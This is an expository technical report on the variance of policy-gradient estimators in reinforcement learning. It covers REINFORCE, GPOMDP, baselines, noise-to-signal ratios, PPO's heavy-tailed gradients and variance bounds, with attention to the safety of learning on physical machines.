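# Variance of policy-gradient estimates and the safety of reinforcement learning on real systems

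## What is a policy gradient, and how is it estimated from trials?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. The controller acts on a system, a formula written by the designer turns the result into a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller so that later trials earn more reward. Policy-gradient methods are a family of these algorithms for controllers with adjustable numbers, such as the gains in a motor controller or the weights of a large neural network. After a batch of trials, the algorithm estimates which small change to those numbers would raise the reward, makes that change, and repeats the process with new trials. In *Bayesian Policy Gradient and Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Ghavamzadeh, Engel and Valko write that work on robots in the early 1990s helped make these methods popular. They say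 the major shortcoming of the methods is that the gradient estimate has high variance, so it takes many trials to get a good one.

Much of this learning can happen in simulation, where a bad trial wastes only computer time, but sometimes no simulator is good enough. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, note that if the learning happens in simulation, only the final controller has to be safe, and the difficulty is keeping it safe in the real world. If the learning has to happen on the actual system, or at least finish there, the controller has to be safe throughout, because the real system, such as a robot arm, runs the worse versions that come before the final one.

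### States, actions and policies

At each time step t the system is in a state sₜ, such as the angles and speeds of a robot arm's joints. The controller applies an action aₜ (say, the motor torques), the reward formula returns a number rₜ, and the system moves to a new state with probability p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). These transition probabilities are called the dynamics, and having no simulator means having no usable version of them.

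The policy is the rule, with adjustable parameters θ, that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). One trial produces a trajectory τ: the record of states, actions and rewards over T time steps, where T is the horizon. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step:

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹rₜ₌ᴛ₋₁

The performance J(θ) is the expected return of the policy with parameters θ, the average over infinitely many trials. Some tasks have no natural end, but with discounting, trials can be cut off after a long enough finite horizon with little effect on the return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away contributes less than one per cent of its undiscounted value.

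Papini and colleagues assume that the reward also contains all the information about danger, so that a broken gripper or a fall results in a low return. This is a strong assumption, but it allows a single number, J(θ), to represent both how well the machine works and how much harm it does.

For actions that are real numbers, such as torques, the usual policy is Gaussian. It computes a mean action from the state, often as a weighted sum θ·φ(s) of the state's features φ(s), and adds normally distributed random variation with standard deviation σ. This σ is the exploration noise. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) points out that adjusting σ controls how widely the controller explores, separately from where it explores. For a choice among a finite list of actions, the usual policy is the softmax, which gives each action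 a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(s, a)), so actions with higher weighted sums are more likely and none has probability zero.

Without randomness, the controller would always do the same thing in the same state and produce no evidence about the alternatives. Randomness also makes the behaviour change smoothly under a policy gradient, because a small change in θ makes only a small change in the action probabilities. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 2000) contrasts this with the older approach of estimating the value of every action and taking the best, in which an arbitrarily small change in one estimate can switch the controller from one action to another.

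### The likelihood-ratio identity

To improve θ, the algorithm needs the gradient ∇J(θ), which lists the slope of J with respect to each parameter. The obvious way to estimate it is to change each parameter slightly in turn, run a batch of trials, and measure the change in return. With a thousand parameters, one update takes a thousand batches. Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, call this prohibitively inefficient for most problems and describe a technique from the late 1960s that estimates every slope from the same trials, without changing any parameters.

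Write P(τ) for the probability that the current policy produces trajectory τ. Then J is a weighted sum over all possible trajectories:

J(θ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

Now differentiate. The return of a given trajectory does not depend on θ; only its probability does. So the derivative falls on P alone:

∇J(θ) = Σ R(τ) ∇P(τ)

Multiply and divide each term by P(τ), and use the fact that ∇P/P is the gradient of log P:

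∇J(θ) = Σ P(τ) · R(τ) · ∇P(τ)/P(τ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log P(τ) ]

This is the likelihood-ratio identity, which holds under mild conditions, chiefly that the derivative and the sum can be swapped. The right-hand side is an average over trajectories from the policy the machine is already running, so we can estimate it by sampling.

There seems to be a catch, since P(τ) contains the unknown dynamics. Written out, it is a long product:

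P(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient then acts on each term separately. The terms for the starting state and for the transitions do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero. Only the policy's own terms survive:

∇log P(τ) = Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Each term on the right is a score, the gradient with respect to θ of the logarithm of the probability of the action taken. The designer can compute the scores exactly because they wrote the policy. For the Gaussian policy, the score is (a − θ·φ(s)) φ(s)/σ², which points in the direction that makes the action taken more likely. For the softmax policy, it is the feature vector of the chosen action minus the average feature vector under the policy.

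The dynamics still matter, of course. They decide which trajectories occur and what those trajectories earn. But they enter only through the samples, and nobody has to model them or differentiate them. Sutton and colleagues reached the same conclusion from another side with their policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a)

Here d(s) is how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The formula has no term for the gradient of d, even though changing θ shifts which states the machine visits.

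The method is limited by how little information it uses. Williams describes such an algorithm as measuring the correlation between variations in local behaviour and variations in overall performance. When a trial goes well, the algorithm has data showing that certain actions were a little above their mean and that the return was high, but no information about why.

### REINFORCE and a one-step example

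The simplest estimator takes the identity at its word. For one trajectory, multiply the whole return by the sum of all the scores, and then average over the N trajectories in the batch:

ĝ = average over the batch of [ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

This method is called REINFORCE, Williams's acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", where the eligibility is the score. He proved that if every parameter has the same step size, the average update points along the gradient. The estimate is unbiased, which means that its mean is the true gradient for any batch size, even N = 1.

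A one-step example shows what unbiasedness does and does not guarantee. There is no state, and the policy has one parameter, θ. The policy draws the action a from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation σ, and the reward is c + k·a, where c and k are constants. The mean reward is m = c + kθ, and since J(θ) = m, the true gradient is k. The score is (a − θ)/σ². The example uses m = 10, k = 1 and σ = 0.1.

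If the action lands one σ above its mean, the reward is 10.1 and the score is 0.1/0.01 = 10, so the REINFORCE estimate is 10.1 × 10 = 101. If it lands one σ below, the reward is 9.9 and the score is −10, so the estimate is −99. Both estimates are far from the true gradient, which is 1.

The two draws are equally likely, and their average is (101 − 99)/2 = 1, which is the true gradient. The same cancellation works at any distance from the mean. A pair of draws z standard deviations above and below the mean gives an average estimate of k·z², and the mean of z² for a normal distribution is 1, so the estimator is unbiased. But the estimate from a single trial is about a hundred times too large in magnitude, and half the time it has the wrong sign. Nearly all of that magnitude comes from the constant 10 in the reward, which does not depend on the action.

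### GPOMDP: leaving out rewards that came first

With a longer horizon REINFORCE has another source of waste. It multiplies the whole return by every score, so an action late in the trial gets credit for rewards that arrived before it. Williams found this version especially slow in simulation and was not surprised, since it spreads credit or blame evenly over all past times. He also sketched the remedy. Causes come before effects, so each reward needs pairing only with the actions taken up to that time:

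ĝ = average over the batch of [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ · Σₕ≤ₜ ∇log π(aₕ | sₕ) ]

The GPOMDP estimator leaves out every product of a reward and the score of a later action. In a trajectory of 100 steps, REINFORCE adds up 10,000 products of one reward and one score, and GPOMDP leaves out 4,950 of them.

Dropping them is legitimate because their mean is zero. Take the reward at step 3 and the action at step 7. By the time the machine reaches state s₇, the reward r₃ is a settled number, and the only thing left to average over is the action. The mean of the score is

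Σₐ π(a | s₇) ∇log π(a | s₇) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s₇) = ∇ Σₐ π(a | s₇) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever θ is. The omitted products therefore contribute nothing to the mean of REINFORCE. They contribute only noise, and Papini and colleagues note that GPOMDP typically has the lower variance.

Later work uses the name "GPOMDP" for the unbiased finite-horizon formula above, and so does the rest of this report. Baxter and Bartlett originally gave the name to a different algorithm, which estimates the gradient of the average reward per step in a system that runs without end. Their algorithm keeps a running sum of past scores, shrinks it at each step by a factor β below 1, and multiplies it by the current reward. The resulting estimate is biased. The bias fades as β approaches 1, but the variance grows roughly as 1/(1 − β), so choosing β means trading bias against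 variance.

### Baselines and critics

The one-step example suggests subtracting the useless 10 before multiplying by the score. A quantity b subtracted from the return in this way is a baseline. It leaves the mean of the estimate alone provided that it does not depend on the action, and the proof is the line above with b in front:

E[ b · ∇log π(a | s) ] = b · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b · ∇1 = 0

Williams proved this for REINFORCE, and Sutton and colleagues showed that any function of the state can serve as the baseline. With b = 10, both draws in the example give exactly 1, although other draws still give different values.

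The baseline b must not depend on the action, because otherwise it cannot be taken outside the sum and the argument fails. (Some action-dependent baselines are valid, but they need a separate argument.) It is easy to break this rule by accident. A natural baseline is the average return of the batch, but each trial's return is part of that average, so the baseline depends on the actions whose scores it multiplies. The mean of the estimate then shrinks to (1 − 1/N) of the true gradient. For N = 10, the mean is a tenth too small, but its direction is still correct. Williams ruled this out by requiring that the baseline never use the current output or the current reward. An average over earlier trials meets this requirement.

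A critic is a learned estimate of future return, used in place of observed returns or alongside them. If the critic serves only as a baseline, the gradient estimate stays unbiased however inaccurate the critic is, but if it replaces the observed returns, its errors generally carry over into the gradient estimate. Sutton and colleagues ruled this out by requiring a special match between the form of the critic and the form of the policy.

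### The update and the loop

Once the algorithm has an estimate ĝ, the update is one line:

θ ← θ + α·ĝ

The step size α is the factor by which the algorithm multiplies the gradient estimate before adding it to θ. The whole method is then a loop:

1. Run the current policy on the machine for N trajectories.
2. Compute ĝ from them, by REINFORCE or GPOMDP.
3. Add α·ĝ to θ.
4. Go back to the first step with the new policy.

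According to Papini and colleagues, people typically choose α and the batch size N by hand and keep them fixed throughout learning. Under mild conditions, the loop converges to a local optimum of J, where no small change to θ improves J.

That guarantee is about where learning ends up, but on a real machine the policies run along the way matter too. Part of the original appeal of policy gradients was that they seemed safer during learning. Baxter and Bartlett complained that a controller built from approximate action values can perform worse than the one it replaces, by as much as the largest error in those values over all states. A short enough step along the true gradient cannot make the policy worse, because J rises in that direction. But the loop steps along the estimate ĝ, and it does not check the new policy before the machine runs it.

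### Variance and the noise-to-signal ratio

How far off is ĝ, typically? The standard measure is the variance of the estimate, which for an unbiased estimator is the expected squared distance between the estimate and the true gradient:

Var(ĝ) = E[ ‖ĝ − ∇J(θ)‖² ]

With many parameters, the variance of the gradient estimate is the sum of the variances of its components, which equals the trace of the covariance matrix. Averaging over N independent trajectories divides this variance by N.

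A variance on its own is hard to read. An error of length 5 hardly matters if the true gradient has length 500, and swamps a gradient of length 0.05. The units get in the way as well: a designer who switches the reward from euros to cents multiplies the variance by 10,000 and learns nothing new. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, therefore divide by the squared length of the true gradient:

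NSR(θ) = Var(ĝ for one trajectory) / ‖∇J(θ)‖²

The noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) has no units. It depends on θ, so it can change during learning, and it is undefined at an optimum, where the true gradient is zero. Han and Yang warn that estimating it accurately often takes impractically many trajectories, and that an estimate from a modest number can be misleading, so they compute it exactly for systems simple enough to allow that.

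In the one-step example, the variance of the gradient estimate from a single trial is m²/σ² + 2k², which comes to 10,002. Because the true gradient is 1, the NSR is also 10,002, and the estimate is typically off by about 100 times the size of the gradient.

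## Where does the variance come from?

In the one-step example, write the action as a = θ + σz, where z is a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The reward is then m + kσz and the score is z/σ. Multiplying them gives the REINFORCE estimate:

ĝ = (m + kσz) · z/σ = (m/σ)·z + k·z²

The variance of z is 1 and the variance of z² is 2. The two terms are uncorrelated, because the mean of z³ is zero. Their variances therefore add up:

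Var(ĝ) = m²/σ² + 2k²

With m = 10, k = 1 and σ = 0.1, that is 10,000 + 2.

Nearly all of the variance comes from the term m²/σ², which does not contain k, the effect of the action. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the best action unchanged but raise the variance from 10,002 to 40,002. The σ² in the denominator comes from the score. With small exploration noise, the actions hardly differ between trials, so the estimator has to magnify small differences in reward to estimate a slope, and this also magnifies everything else in the reward. Cutting σ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the variance to 1,000,002. This is awkward on a real machine, because smaller exploration noise is gentler on it.

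A baseline of 10 would remove the m²/σ² term and leave only 2k². If the reward also contains noise that is independent of the action and has standard deviation ν, the variance grows by ν²/σ², and no constant baseline can remove this term.

### Start states, actions and disturbances

A real trial has several kinds of chance in it. The machine starts in a slightly different state each time, the policy adds exploration noise to the actions, and the dynamics and rewards have randomness of their own, such as gusts of wind or sensor error. The law of total variance splits the variance between them:

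Var(ĝ) = Var( E[ĝ | s₀] ) + E[ Var( E[ĝ | s₀, z] | s₀ ) ] + E[ Var( ĝ | s₀, z ) ]

Here z stands for all the exploration-noise draws in the trial. The terms on the right-hand side are, from left to right, the contributions of the start state, of the exploration noise, and of the dynamics and rewards.

Take a cart that starts s₀ metres from a target, where s₀ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ₀ = 1. The cart makes one move a, a disturbance w pushes it, and it ends at s₁ = s₀ + a + w. The reward is −s₁². The policy is a = θs₀ + σz with θ = −0.5 and σ = 0.1, so the cart covers half the distance on average. The true gradient is −1, which means that a more negative θ, and so a longer move, would be better. The variance of a one-trial REINFORCE estimate splits like this:

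| Source of variance | No disturbance | Disturbance with standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Exploration noise | 104.4 | 149.7 |
| Disturbance | 0 | 90.5 |
| Total | 106.4 | 242.2 |

The true gradient has length 1, so the totals are also the noise-to-signal ratios. The disturbance adds its own row and raises the exploration row from 104 to 150. The disturbance increases the average cost whatever the cart does, so it acts like the useless constant in the one-step example.

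The small number for the start state is misleading. Without the disturbance, the estimate is

ĝ = −(s₀z/σ)(0.5s₀ + σz)² = −( 0.25·s₀³z/σ + s₀²z² + σs₀z³ )

The term with s₀³/σ is usually by far the largest. A cart that starts far from the target has both a large cost and a large score, and the sign of their product depends on z, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. This term alone has variance 0.0625 × 15σ₀⁶/σ², or about 94. The law of total variance counts it as exploration noise because its sign depends on z, but it is large because the start states are widely spread.

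### Exact scaling in one step

The cart is a small example of a linear system with quadratic cost, a standard test problem in control theory. The next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action, and the cost is a weighted sum of their squares. Han and Yang derived the exact variance of REINFORCE for a single step of any such system without disturbances. When the start-state spread σ₀ is much larger than σ, the variance scales as σ₀⁶/σ² and the NSR as σ₀²/σ².

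The NSR rises more slowly because the true gradient also grows with σ₀. In the cart example, doubling σ₀ multiplies the largest part of the variance by 64 and the squared gradient by 16, so the NSR rises about fourfold. Han and Yang also computed the NSR over a grid of values of σ₀ and σ for a double integrator, a mass that a controller pushes along a line. The NSR rose sharply with wide starts and little exploration, as the formula predicts.

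Many algorithms also learn σ, usually through its logarithm. The NSR for log σ grows as σ shrinks, even though its score, z² − 1, has no σ in the denominator. By Han and Yang's scaling, the squared gradient for log σ falls as σ⁴ while the variance of its estimate levels off at a multiple of σ₀⁴, so the NSR grows as σ₀⁴/σ⁴. In the cart example without disturbances, the NSR is about 1,300 for log σ, which controls how much the algorithm explores, and 106 for θ.

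### Longer trials

With more steps there are more scores to add up. Suppose every step pays the same reward r whatever the machine does, with no discounting, and that each step's score has variance 1/σ². The true gradient is zero. REINFORCE multiplies the return, rT, by the sum of T uncorrelated scores, so its variance is

r²T² · T/σ² = r²T³/σ²

The variance grows as the cube of the trial length T, so a trial ten times as long gives a thousand times the variance. Two of the factors of T come from the size of the return, and the third comes from the number of scores.

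Some of this variance comes from crediting actions with earlier rewards. GPOMDP leaves those products out, which changes T³ into 1² + 2² + … + T². For T = 100, this reduces 1,000,000 to 338,350, so misplaced credit accounts for about two thirds of REINFORCE's variance in this example. The remaining third stays because an action could have affected any reward that follows it, so GPOMDP keeps those products even when the action had no effect. Han and Yang mapped the NSR of both estimators across a range of policies and found that the two maps looked much alike.

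Discounting also helps because it caps the return, so the variance of REINFORCE in this example grows in proportion to T instead of T³.

### Stable and unstable loops

The constant-reward example leaves out the fact that actions move the system, and that the new state then determines the next action. Engineers call a system together with its controller a closed loop. For a linear system with state matrix A, action matrix B and a policy whose mean action is Ks, the closed loop is

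sₜ₊₁ = F·sₜ + B·(exploration noise), with F = A + BK

If the state is a single number, each step multiplies any deviation from the target by F. After 30 steps, about 4 per cent of a deviation is left if F = 0.9, while the deviation is 17 times as large if F = 1.1. When the state has several components, F is a matrix, and stability depends on its spectral radius ρ(F), the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The loop is stable, meaning that deviations die out, if ρ(F) is below 1, and unstable if it is above 1.

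The spectral radius describes only the long-run growth or decay of a state. Preiss, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Variance of Policy Gradient Estimators for the Linear-Quadratic Regulator*, point out that a matrix with small eigenvalues can still enlarge a state greatly at first. For example, the matrix with rows (0.1, 10) and (0, 0.1) has spectral radius 0.1 but turns the state (0, 1) into (10, 0.1) in one step.

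To handle T steps, Han and Yang stack all the states of a trial into one long vector, which turns the trial into a single large step that they can treat exactly. One matrix then maps the start state to this vector. Their Theorem 9 shows that the squared norm of this matrix is at least the largest of the squared norms of the powers Fᵗ, for t from 0 to T − 1, and at most their sum. As T grows, the matrix's squared norm therefore stays bounded if ρ(F) is below 1 and can grow as ρ(F)²ᵀ if ρ(F) is above 1.

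The variance grows even faster than the state, because the state appears once in the score and squared in the cost. The estimate therefore scales roughly with the cube of the state, and its variance with the sixth power. With F = 1.1 and 30 steps, the state grows by a factor of 17 and the variance by a factor of about 28 million. The true gradient also grows, roughly with the square of the state, so the NSR grows more slowly than the variance, but still exponentially.

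Han and Yang checked the prediction on four systems, each with two state variables and one control. They kept the start-state and action noise fixed, computed the exact variance, and plotted it against T. They report that the variance stayed bounded when ρ(F) was below 1, grew roughly polynomially when ρ(F) was 1, and grew exponentially when ρ(F) was above 1.

The variance is not always bounded, even in a stable loop. In the paper's formula for the log σ part, one term grows in proportion to the number of steps T, because each step adds a new score and REINFORCE multiplies it by the whole return. This growth can easily look flat next to an exponential curve.

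Preiss and colleagues studied the same class of problem seven years earlier, without discounting and with random disturbances at every step. For a stable loop with one state variable and one action, they proved a lower bound on the mean square of the estimate that grows as T³ in long trials. At an optimum, the true gradient is zero, so the mean square equals the variance. The T³ arises as it did in the constant-reward example. The disturbances keep the state moving, so the cost settles at a steady average per step, and REINFORCE multiplies the accumulated cost by a sum of scores that gains a term at every step. *On the Analysis of Model-free Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2020) gives an upper bound for stable policies that also grows as T³. It is therefore safer to say that the variance grows no faster than some power of T when the loop is stable, and exponentially when it is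 unstable.

Preiss and colleagues also measured the variance on randomly generated systems, mostly with trials of 10 steps. It rose only moderately as ρ(F) approached the threshold of 1 and did not explode there. This fits Han and Yang's result, because in a short trial a loop just above the threshold behaves much like one just below it. After 10 steps, a factor of 1.01 per step multiplies a deviation by 1.10, and a factor of 0.99 multiplies it by 0.90. The variance in short trials is therefore a poor warning that a loop is close to unstable.

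Exploring more reduces the variance only up to a point. In another of their experiments, each level of disturbance had one level of action noise that minimised the variance, and this noise level rose with the disturbance. The cart behaves the same way, because a small σ inflates the score and a large σ adds to the cost. Without disturbances, its variance is lowest at σ = 0.5, where it is 20 instead of 106.

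The lowest variance did not give the fastest learning, though. When Preiss and colleagues ran REINFORCE on one random system, larger action noise led to faster convergence at every level of disturbance they tried. They tested the learned controllers with all noise switched off, so their learning curves leave out any harm that noisy actions would do during training on a real machine.

### Policies that react sharply

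For a Gaussian policy, the score is z/σ times the derivative of the mean action with respect to θ. In the cart example, this derivative is s₀. For a neural network, it can take almost any value, and Han and Yang's upper bound for general nonlinear systems grows with the size of the derivative. They note that the best controllers for physical systems are often "bang-bang", meaning they switch between full force in one direction and full force in the other, for example to swing up a pendulum.

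Suppose, for example, that a policy pushes left below a threshold θ and right above it, with a narrow zone around θ where the push changes smoothly from left to right. Outside the zone, moving θ slightly barely changes the policy, so the score is close to zero. Inside the zone, the score is very large. If the zone becomes half as wide, the score inside it doubles and about half as many states fall there, so the mean square of the score doubles. The information about θ then comes from fewer trials, each with a larger and noisier effect on the estimate, and a small batch might not contain any of them.

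### Reusing old trials

So far, every trial has come from the policy whose gradient the algorithm wants. That is expensive on a real machine, since each batch serves for one update and then goes in the bin. An alternative is to reuse old trials through importance sampling, which weights each old trajectory by how much more or less probable it is under the new policy. The unknown dynamics cancel again, and the weight is a product of one probability ratio per step:

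w(τ) = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

The weighted average is still unbiased, but the weights add variance. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Papini and colleagues, 2018) expresses the variance of the weights as d₂ − 1, where d₂ is the mean of w² over trajectories from the old policy. The paper also uses the effective sample size N/d₂, which is roughly the number of fresh trajectories that N old ones are worth.

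The problem comes from multiplying the ratios across steps. Suppose the new policy's mean action differs from the old one by only 0.2σ in every state. The mean square of a single ratio is then e^0.04, or about 1.04. Over 100 steps it grows to e⁴, or about 55, so 1,000 old trajectories are about as informative as 18 fresh ones. Over 200 steps, they are about as informative as a third of one. Metelli and colleagues give a general bound of the same form, which raises d₂ for a single action in the worst state to the power of the horizon. They call this bound extremely conservative and replace it with an estimate from the data.

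Their algorithm subtracts a penalty that grows with the estimated d₂, to discourage policies too far from the old one. They varied the strength of this penalty on a simulated cart-pole, where a cart has to balance a pole. With a weak penalty, the effective sample size fell, the variance of the weights rose and the final return was lower. A strong penalty kept the variance of the weights low but held the policy so close to the old one that it never reached the optimum. An intermediate penalty worked best.

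Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used policy-gradient methods, takes many gradient steps on each batch. It avoids the long product by giving each action a single ratio. This is accurate only while the new policy stays close to the old one, because the single ratio does not correct for changes in which states the machine visits.

Even a single ratio can have infinite variance. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, use an example with two Gaussian policies that have the same mean and different exploration noise. If the new σ is no larger than the old one, the ratio has a ceiling. If it is larger, the probability that the ratio exceeds t falls only as a power of t, with exponent

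σ_new² / (σ_new² − σ_old²)

The variance is finite only if this exponent is above 2, which requires σ_new² to be less than twice σ_old². Raising σ from 0.10 to 0.12 gives an exponent of about 3.3, so the variance is finite, but raising it to 0.15 gives 1.8, which makes the variance infinite. In this example, an algorithm can safely reuse old trials to learn to explore less, but not to learn to explore much more.

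### Heavy tails

A distribution whose extremes thin out this slowly is called heavy-tailed. Its variance, even when finite, is an incomplete guide because rare, very large errors make up much of it. If the error in one component of a batch gradient is normal, about one batch in a thousand is off by more than 3.3 standard deviations. If we know only the variance, the best general guarantee (Chebyshev's inequality) allows one batch in a thousand to be off by about 32 standard deviations. Even one such batch matters when a machine has to run whatever policy the update produces.

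Garg and colleagues measured how heavy-tailed PPO's gradients are on eight simulated robot-control tasks. They used kurtosis, which averages the fourth power of the deviations from the mean, so it responds strongly to outliers. They measured the first gradient step on each batch separately from the later steps on the same data. At the first step, the old and new policies are identical, so every ratio between their action probabilities is 1.

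On the first steps, the gradients became more heavy-tailed as training went on. The cause was the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. When Garg and colleagues divided the gradients by the advantages, the heavy tails disappeared. The outliers were mostly negative advantages, from actions that went much worse than predicted.

When PPO ran without its usual clipping (limits on the ratios, the critic's updates and the length of the gradient), the probability ratios added heavy tails of their own on the later steps. These tails grew with each step away from the policy that had collected the data. Clipping counteracted most of this, but it didn't reduce the outliers in the advantages.

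Garg and colleagues then tested whether the tails harm training. Without clipping, raising the number of passes over each batch from 10 to 20 or 30 made training unstable and lowered the rewards. Cutting off extreme negative advantages improved the results on five of the eight tasks, although they had to tune the cutoff for each task. They also replaced the plain average of the gradients with a kind of median of block averages, which a few outliers cannot shift much. On seven tasks, this brought the unclipped version's performance close to that of ordinary PPO.

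These tests are good evidence that outliers hurt PPO, at least in simulation. They do not establish that the variance is infinite in practice, because a finite sample always has a finite kurtosis and, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge, the true tail exponent is notoriously difficult to estimate. Garg and colleagues also cite work by Chung and others in which heavier tails, at the same variance, improved exploration on small problems, but they suspect that with neural networks the instability outweighs this benefit.

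Capping large negative advantages would be more questionable on a real machine than in simulation. If the reward carries all the information about danger, as Papini and colleagues assume, then a fall or a collision appears as a large negative advantage. Capping it steadies the gradient, but it also gives every accident beyond the cap the same advantage, however severe.

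## How large can the variance be?

The exact variance formulas for Han and Yang's linear systems depend on the dynamics, which are not available to the learning algorithm. An upper bound is a number the variance cannot exceed. The most useful bounds depend only on quantities that a designer knows or chooses, such as the largest possible reward, the exploration noise σ, the discount factor γ and the horizon T.

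The best-known bounds build on one another. *Analysis and Improvement of Policy Gradient Estimation* (Zhao, Hachiya and colleagues, 2011) gives bounds for Gaussian policies. *Adaptive Step–Size for Policy Gradient Methods* (Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta, 2013) adapts one of its theorems to bound the variance of both REINFORCE and GPOMDP. Papini and colleagues extended these results to a wider class of policies in the 2022 version of their paper.

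### The bound for REINFORCE

Take a Gaussian policy whose mean action is θ·φ(s), with a fixed σ. Suppose that no reward is larger than R in absolute value and that no feature vector φ(s) is longer than M. Without a baseline, the bound of Pirotta and colleagues for a batch of N trajectories is

Var(ĝ) ≤ (M²/σ²) · T · R²(1 − γᵀ)² / ( N(1 − γ)² )

The proof is short:

1. The variance equals the mean square of the estimate minus the squared length of the true gradient, so it is at most the mean square.
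2. The return is at most R(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = R(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) in absolute value. Putting this ceiling in place of the return leaves only the mean squared length of the sum of the scores.
3. Multiplying out that squared length gives the squared lengths of the T scores plus cross terms, which are products of scores from different steps. The cross terms have mean zero.
4. Each score is φ(s)z/σ, where z is a standard normal draw, so its mean squared length is at most M²/σ². There are T of them, and averaging over N trajectories divides the total by N.

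The cross terms vanish for the same reason that GPOMDP can drop some of its products. The earlier score is already fixed when the policy draws the later action, and the later score has mean zero. This works only because step 2 took the return out of the average. The return depends on both actions, so if it were still inside, the product could have a nonzero mean.

The bound is exact for some tasks, even though it replaces the return with its largest possible value. Suppose again that every step gives the same reward R whatever the machine does, and that every feature vector has length M. The true gradient is zero and the return always equals its maximum, so the variance equals the bound. Lowering this bound therefore requires further assumptions about the task.

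### Drawing the parameters once per trial

The factor T in the bound counts the scores in a trajectory. Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE), which Sehnke and colleagues proposed in 2008, needs only one score per trial. As *Model-Based Policy Gradients with Parameter-Based Exploration by Least-Squares Conditional Density Estimation* (2013) describes it, the algorithm draws the parameters θ from a normal distribution before the trial, and the controller then runs with those parameters and no exploration noise until the trial ends. The algorithm learns the mean η and the standard deviation ω of that distribution. In the notation used here, the estimator given in *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) is

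ĝ = average over the batch of [ R(τ) · ∇log p(θ | η, ω) ]

With d parameters, the score for η has mean squared length d/ω². The proof above then gives

Var(ĝ) ≤ (d/ω²) · R²(1 − γᵀ)² / ( N(1 − γ)² )

According to *Efficient Sample Reuse in Policy Gradients with Parameter-based Exploration* (2013), the variance of PGPE does not increase with the trial length T. With discounting, this holds for long trials because the return cannot exceed a fixed limit. Without discounting, the return can grow in proportion to T, so the bound on the variance grows as T², compared with T³ for REINFORCE.

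Comparing the two bounds fairly requires the same amount of action noise in both methods. Parameter noise ω gives the action a standard deviation of at most ωM, so we set ω = σ/M. The PGPE bound is then d/T times the REINFORCE bound. With trials of 200 steps, the PGPE bound is 50 times smaller for a controller with 4 gains and 50 times larger for one with 10,000 parameters.

A smaller upper bound does not prove that the variance is smaller, so Zhao and colleagues compared the variances directly. They proved that PGPE has the smaller variance under what they call a mild assumption, and that it compares favourably when each method uses its best possible baseline.

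PGPE sends smooth commands to the motors, which is an advantage on a real machine, but a bad parameter draw lasts for the whole trial. Suppose the closed loop multiplies a deviation by a factor F at each step, and the parameter noise gives F a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Then F is above 1, and the loop is unstable, in about 16 per cent of trials. Exploration noise added to the actions disturbs the machine without changing F.

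### Smoothing policies

Only step 4 of the proof used the fact that the policy was Gaussian. Any other policy will do if its scores have a limited mean squared length, and this is how Papini and colleagues generalise the result. They call a class of policies smoothing if three constants exist such that, in every state and for every θ,

- the mean length of the score is at most ξ₁,
- the mean squared length of the score is at most ξ₂,
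- the mean size of the matrix of second derivatives of log π(a | s) is at most ξ₃ (size here means the spectral norm, the most that the matrix can stretch a vector).

All the means are over the actions the policy might take in that state. The variance bounds use only ξ₂. The other two constants help bound how sharply J can curve as θ changes, which matters for choosing a safe step size.

The Gaussian and softmax policies belong to this class if the features are bounded by M. Papini and colleagues give the softmax a temperature κ, which divides θ·φ(s, a) before the exponential, so a higher temperature makes the action more random.

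| Constant | Gaussian | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| ξ₁ | 2M/(√(2π)·σ) | 2M/κ |
| ξ₂ | M²/σ² | 4M²/κ² |
| ξ₃ | M²/σ² | 2M²/κ² |

The temperature plays the same part as σ. Halving either one quadruples ξ₂ and therefore quadruples every variance bound that contains it.

The softmax value of ξ₂ is larger than it needs to be. The score is the chosen action's feature vector minus the average feature vector, divided by κ. Papini and colleagues bound the length of each of these two vectors by M, so their difference has length at most 2M, which gives ξ₂ = 4M²/κ². But a random vector's mean squared distance from its average is at most its mean squared length, which here is at most M². So ξ₂ = M²/κ² also works, and it makes the softmax variance bounds four times smaller.

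### Comparing REINFORCE and GPOMDP

For any smoothing policy, the bounds of Papini and colleagues are

REINFORCE: Var(ĝ) ≤ T ξ₂R²(1 − γᵀ)² / ( N(1 − γ)² )

GPOMDP: Var(ĝ) ≤ ξ₂R²(1 − γᵀ) / ( N(1 − γ)³ )

Setting ξ₂ = M²/σ² gives back the Gaussian bounds of Pirotta and colleagues.

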